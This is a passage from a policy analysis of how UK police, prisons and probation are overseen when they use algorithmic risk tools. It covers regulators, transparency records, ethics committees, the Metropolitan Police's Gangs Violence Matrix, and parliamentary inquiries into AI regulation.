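Public bodies usually use an equality impact assessment to show that they have met the equality duty, which South Wales Police breached in *Bridges*. The body describes a new policy, estimates how it will affect people by ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics, and says what it will do about any harm. Scottish regulations require many public bodies, including Police Scotland, to publish the results. In England, a force can meet the duty without producing a document, but it would then have little evidence of compliance to show a judge.

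The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can investigate whether a body has complied with the duty and order it to comply. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the EHRC had strong powers to gather evidence but too little money to use them. The government had kept the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. She said that with better funding the EHRC could do more in less regulated areas, including criminal justice.

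Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a police force must write a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. If the assessment shows a high risk, the force must consult the Information Commissioner's Office, which gives written advice. However, the force itself first judges how serious the risk is, and it does not have to publish the assessment.

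William Malcolm of the ICO told the same hearing that the regulator had "no veto as such" over high-risk processing. It can order an organisation to stop once it finds a breach, but by then the tool may have been in use for years. A newer power could be more useful. Under the 2025 Act, the ICO can require an organisation to commission and pay for a technical report from an outside expert. In principle, such a report could supply the missing false positive rates by ethnic group for the Ministry of Justice's reoffending scores, but the ICO would first have to decide that the question deserved its limited time.

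An honest assessment does not guarantee change either. The prison service's careful equality analysis of its categorisation policy found that the digital system had not reduced ethnic imbalances, but the service kept using it.

### Transparency records

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body explains what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff use the output and what risks it poses. Ministers made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, and later for some agencies that deal with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The requirement rests on government policy rather than statute and does not apply to police forces. A few forces have published records voluntarily, including one for a domestic abuse tool that Thames Valley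 and Hampshire police developed.

The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had registered a tool since registration became compulsory. A batch of records appeared the following month. The timing suggests that bad publicity led departments to comply after the policy alone had failed to.

The prison service's description of its Violence in Prisons Estimator is one of these records. Without it, the public would know almost nothing about the model. But the standard allowed HMPPS to fill in the section on bias by stating that the model had passed its tests, without giving any results by ethnic group.

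Nobody at the centre of government seems to be in charge of enforcement. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked who was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that each department was responsible for its own. The Government Digital Service, which publishes the transparency standard, also works on common standards and shares good practice. Onwurah asked what powers it had to enforce those standards, and Narayan said this was outside his portfolio and offered to write to her.

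Members also asked the ICO whether a public body could meet its legal duty of transparency just by publishing one of these records. Malcolm replied that the ICO used and endorsed the framework, which did not answer the question. Publishing a record is probably not enough, because it describes the tool in general, and a prisoner who wants to know why software suggested Category B needs the facts about his own case.

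### Checklists, and an ethics committee that said no

ALGO-CARE, the checklist by Oswald and colleagues, takes its name from eight headings: advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. "Granularity" covers whether a tool's data and categories are detailed enough for decisions about individuals. Under "ownership", a force asks whether its contract gives it the right to inspect and update a supplier's software. If South Wales Police had answered this question properly, it would not have had to rely in *Bridges* on the manufacturer's assurances about the training data.

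Police chiefs have recommended ALGO-CARE to forces but cannot make them use it. The newer Responsible AI Checklist for Policing, from PROBabLE Futures, is also voluntary. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald, 2025) describes PROBabLE Futures as a four-year project evaluating probabilistic AI in criminal justice. Forces rarely publish completed checklists, and nobody appears to have tested whether forces that use them end up with better tools. A checklist can remind a busy project team of a question it had missed, but it is much less useful when the team has already decided to go ahead and writes its answers to fit.

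The West Midlands police and crime commissioner and chief constable set up a data ethics committee in 2019, with members from outside the force, including specialists in law and technology. The committee reviews proposals from the force's analysts and can support them, ask for changes or more information, or advise against them. The chief constable then decides. The commissioner publishes the committee's papers and minutes.

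Its best-known refusal concerned Most Serious Violence, a model that scored people already known to the West Midlands and West Yorkshire forces on how likely they were to commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. West Midlands Police led the work as part of the National Data Analytics Solution, which the Home Office funded. Matt Burgess's *Police built an AI to predict violent crime. It was seriously flawed* (Wired, 2020) reports that the developers at first believed up to 75% of the people the model flagged in the West Midlands would go on to commit such an offence. After they corrected an error in how they had defined the training data, the figure fell to between 14% and 19%.

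In the summer of 2020, the committee unanimously rejected a proposal to continue with the model in that form. The police never used it operationally.

This was a good outcome, but an easy test of the committee's influence. The developers had found the error, and few chief constables would have insisted on a model that was wrong four times out of five. A committee's advice would matter more if it opposed a tool that worked fairly well and that the force badly wanted. The publicity may have been more valuable than the vote. Burgess could report the failure because the committee's documents were public. A force without such a committee could have abandoned or adopted a similar model without anyone outside hearing about it.

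Many forces have an ethics committee, but few have one that specialises in data. The field also relies heavily on Marion Oswald, who co-wrote ALGO-CARE, chaired the West Midlands committee and leads PROBabLE Futures. Her record doesn't suggest she is lenient with the police, but national oversight should not depend so much on one professor's time.

### The Gangs Violence Matrix

Outsiders had to force London's Metropolitan Police to correct its Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of people whom officers linked to gangs, after it was already in use. The force set it up in 2012, following the previous year's riots. Each person had a harm score, based on police records of violence and weapons, and a colour of red, amber or green. The force shared the information with other services, including councils.

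Amnesty International UK's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) reported that the database held 3,806 people in October 2017. Of these, 78% were black, compared with 27% of the people the force held responsible for serious youth violence. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because gang violence and serious youth violence are not the same thing. Amnesty's other main finding, which is harder to dismiss, was that about 40% of those listed, or roughly 1,500 people, had a harm score of zero, meaning they posed no known risk of violence by the force's own measure.

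The ICO investigated and issued an enforcement notice in November 2018 for serious breaches of data protection law. The Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, some boroughs kept informal lists of people whom officers had removed from it, and the force shared the data too widely. After using the database for six years, the force could not produce an equality impact assessment. The ICO gave it six months to fix these problems.

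The wide sharing had already led to a leak. In 2017, a Newham Council employee emailed an unredacted version, with details of 203 people, to 44 recipients. Rival gang members later obtained photographs of the information through Snapchat. The ICO fined the council £145,000 in 2019, though it could not say whether the leak had led to any particular attack.

A review by the London mayor's office, published in December 2018, provided some evidence in the police's favour. It found that people tended to commit and suffer less violence after officers added them to the Matrix. But officers were likely to add people when their behaviour was at its worst, and many young men offend less as they get older, so a fall was likely even if the Matrix had no effect.

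The ICO's notice led the force to clean up the database but not to close it. The rapper and writer Awate Suleiman, who had struggled to find out whether the police had listed him, brought a legal challenge with the campaign group UNJUST and lawyers from Liberty. In November 2022, before a full hearing, the force accepted that the Matrix had breached the right to private life. It agreed to remove more than 1,000 people in the lowest risk group.

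The Metropolitan Police closed its Gangs Violence Matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which selects people for their violence rather than for supposed gang membership. This addresses one of the main objections to the Matrix, that "gang" is a vague label officers may apply more readily to groups of young black men. The new assessment still relies on police records. To judge whether it is fairer, outsiders would need figures for each ethnic group on how many people are listed, what scores they receive, and how many later commit a violent offence.

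Outside pressure worked, but the closure came nearly six years after Amnesty's report and required a charity with researchers, a regulator willing to act, and a claimant with lawyers. Stephenson described a similar dependence on outside help in a case about facial recognition at work. The software had failed to recognise a black Uber Eats driver, who could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support.

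### What freedom of information requests revealed

Much of what the public knows about these tools, including the evaluation of the prison categorisation pilot and Durham's use of Mosaic, comes from requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone can ask a public body for information, and the body must provide it unless an exemption applies or finding it would cost too much. But the person asking needs some idea of what exists, and the body has to release only information it already holds, so nobody can use the Act to make it test a tool.

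In April 2025, Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry had since renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". According to Statewatch, the work began in January 2023 under Rishi Sunak's government, and Greater Manchester Police supplied data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The data-sharing agreement listed information about mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. Statewatch believed that the records included people with no convictions, such as victims and people who had asked the police for help.

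The ministry denied this, saying it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. It described the project as research into whether other data could improve the assessment of serious violence by people on probation, and promised to publish a report.

That report is almost certainly the study by Setchi and colleagues, published later in 2025. It supports the ministry on the central point, because the models scored only people already known to probation. But Statewatch had reason to worry about unproven information, since the researchers tested police records of dropped charges and uncharged incidents. If Statewatch had not asked, the public would not have learned about the use of this data until the work was finished, when it was too late to object.

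Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, another article from the same month, quotes Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now helps to run a social enterprise, as saying that structural racism "may be coded into" OASys scores. His caution is appropriate because the ministry's 2024 test found that the serious-reoffending score was too low for black people when compared with recorded reoffending.

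### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty's *Automated Racism* (2025) drew on freedom of information requests to identify 33 UK police forces that had used predictive policing tools. Of these, 32 had used them to predict where crime would happen, and 11 to predict who would offend. Amnesty argued that predictions based on police records send officers back to the places they already patrol. It called for a ban on both types of tool.

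The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources and that the public would expect them to concentrate on the places with the most reported crime. It defended hotspot patrols as an effective deterrent. It also acknowledged that tools such as stop and search can do damage, particularly to black people.

Both sides have a point, partly because they have different tools in mind. A map of last month's burglaries relies mainly on calls from victims, so extra patrols add few entries, but a map of drug possession mostly shows where officers searched people. Amnesty's count of 33 forces measures how common predictive tools are, not how accurate they are, and it combines simple maps with elaborate models. In their reply, the police defend patrols but say little about the 11 forces that scored individuals, where a mistake keeps affecting a particular person.

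A total ban would also have a drawback that Amnesty does not fully address. Officers would still decide where to patrol and whom to watch, using the same records and their own memories, and researchers would find it harder to measure the bias in those choices. The argument for a ban is stronger for tools that score people who have no convictions, because the police are acting on a suspicion that no court has tested.

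### Two parliamentary inquiries, four years apart

In *Technology Rules?* (2022), the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for a national statutory body to set scientific standards and certify each new technology before the police could use it. It also wanted Parliament to put general principles into law. According to Biometric Update's *Hand wringing about AI spreads to government and big business*, the committee called for a register of all algorithms in use and a "duty of candour" that would oblige the police to be open about them. The peers also worried about users deferring to the technology, a common attitude they summarised as "the computer must be right", according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*.

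The government rejected most of these proposals in June 2022. It argued that a comprehensive set of checks already existed, that police and crime commissioners and the courts held forces to account, and that a compulsory register or new principles in statute were unnecessary. By then, the courts had found against South Wales Police, and the ICO against the Metropolitan Police. In both cases the checks had worked, as ministers could point out, but only after the police had used the tools for years, and because somebody complained.

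The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, returned to the subject in a report published on 14 September 2026. The committee examined the whole economy and concluded that existing law was "patchy and confused". One member, Baroness Hamwee, had chaired the Lords inquiry. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations among the report's 59 findings. The table compares the main proposals with the position in early December 2026.

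| | Lords committee, 2022 | Joint Committee, 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Principles in statute for technology in the justice system | A dedicated AI Bill, with stricter duties for riskier systems | No AI Bill; plans for a law on police facial recognition |
| Approval before use | A national body certifies tools | High-risk systems need prior approval | PoliceAI, the new national centre, will test products and advise forces |
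| Openness | A compulsory register and a duty of candour | A duty to disclose the use of AI and explain what it is for | A public register of police AI planned |
| Human decisions | People should always take the final decision | A person's presence is not enough | Automated decisions by police lawful with safeguards, since February 2026 |

The most far-reaching proposals in the committee's 2026 report were bans on subliminal techniques, emotional inference and "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", as well as on very powerful systems that could escape human control. A public consultation would settle the exact list. The effect on criminal justice would depend almost entirely on how "inappropriate" is interpreted. Amnesty would apply the word to any score that predicts who will offend, while the Ministry of Justice presumably would not apply it to OASys.

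Prior approval would probably change more in practice. The probation service used its serious-reoffending score for a decade before the ministry published any validation of it, and a regulator could have demanded the results before the score was first used. But HART's accuracy fell within a few years of it being built, so a regulator would also need to retest tools after approving them. Approval also takes time, which could have further delayed the replacements for the ministry's old reoffending score.

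Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which nobody would allow on the market without a specialist regulator. Narayan thought it was more like the internet, a general-purpose technology that existing regulators can deal with where it causes harm. When she asked which regulators could block a system from being deployed, he pointed first to the conditions for automated decisions in the 2025 Act. That answer is weak for policing, because the conditions do not apply when a person has a meaningful part in the decision, as officials say is the case with nearly every risk tool. Stephenson was more cautious about a new regulator, saying that the government should first give the existing ones enough money to do their work together.

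It is also unclear whether an AI Bill would cover the most widely used tools. The committee broadly describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". The OASys predictors apply fixed weights to a list of facts, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues do not class them as AI. The Gangs Violence Matrix was a scored list. If Parliament defined AI by its ability to learn, prison and probation staff could keep using unapproved formulas on a person's file, while a chatbot that summarised the same file might need a licence. Narayan told the committee that existing legal responsibilities are the same whether an organisation uses AI or simple linear regression. A new law on justice tools would do well to keep that principle and define the tools by the decisions they influence.

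### Prisoners and the human in the loop

The committee's summary says that the harms it heard about included profiling prisoners in ways that "disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people". The Prison Reform Trust and others had given it evidence on this. The wording is defensible, given the ethnic imbalance in the higher security categories, but it does not establish whether software, staff or earlier policing is responsible. The published tests cannot settle this either, so the finding supports compelling the prison service to release data more than it supports banning a particular tool.

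The committee contradicted the usual official defence on human oversight. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its conclusion that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be well informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This test is stricter than requiring that staff have the authority to disagree. A prison offender manager who sees a suggested category before forming her own opinion might fail it, even if she reads the whole file afterwards.

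Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the government department responsible for the transparency standard, adds, writing in a personal capacity, that the reviewer needs real permission to act on that view and enough time to do so. A custody sergeant with 40 cases may have the permission but not the time. Crick also says that the suspect or prisoner needs to know that a tool was involved, understand enough to challenge it, and have somewhere to take the complaint.

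The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR. This change may not protect people in the criminal justice system. If ministers amended only the UK GDPR, a rejected job applicant would gain protection, but a man in a police cell would not, because his case falls under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

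### The government's missing reply

Ministers had two months to respond to the report. They missed the 14 November deadline, according to the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the Open Rights Group posted on 1 December. The signatories include the heads of Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, and JUSTICE's legal director. They think the silence may be a sign that the government overlooks human rights in its approach to AI. A late reply is weak evidence of that, since governments often miss such deadlines.

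Nine days after the report came out, a minister wrote to another parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). That wording does not commit the government to any of them. Labour had told Parliament in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later no Bill had followed. A law aimed at those models would not necessarily cover a reoffending score.

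The campaigners also ask for a Bill with no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. Ministers would find this hardest to accept in policing, where the 2025 Act already lets forces withhold the safeguards for some automated decisions.
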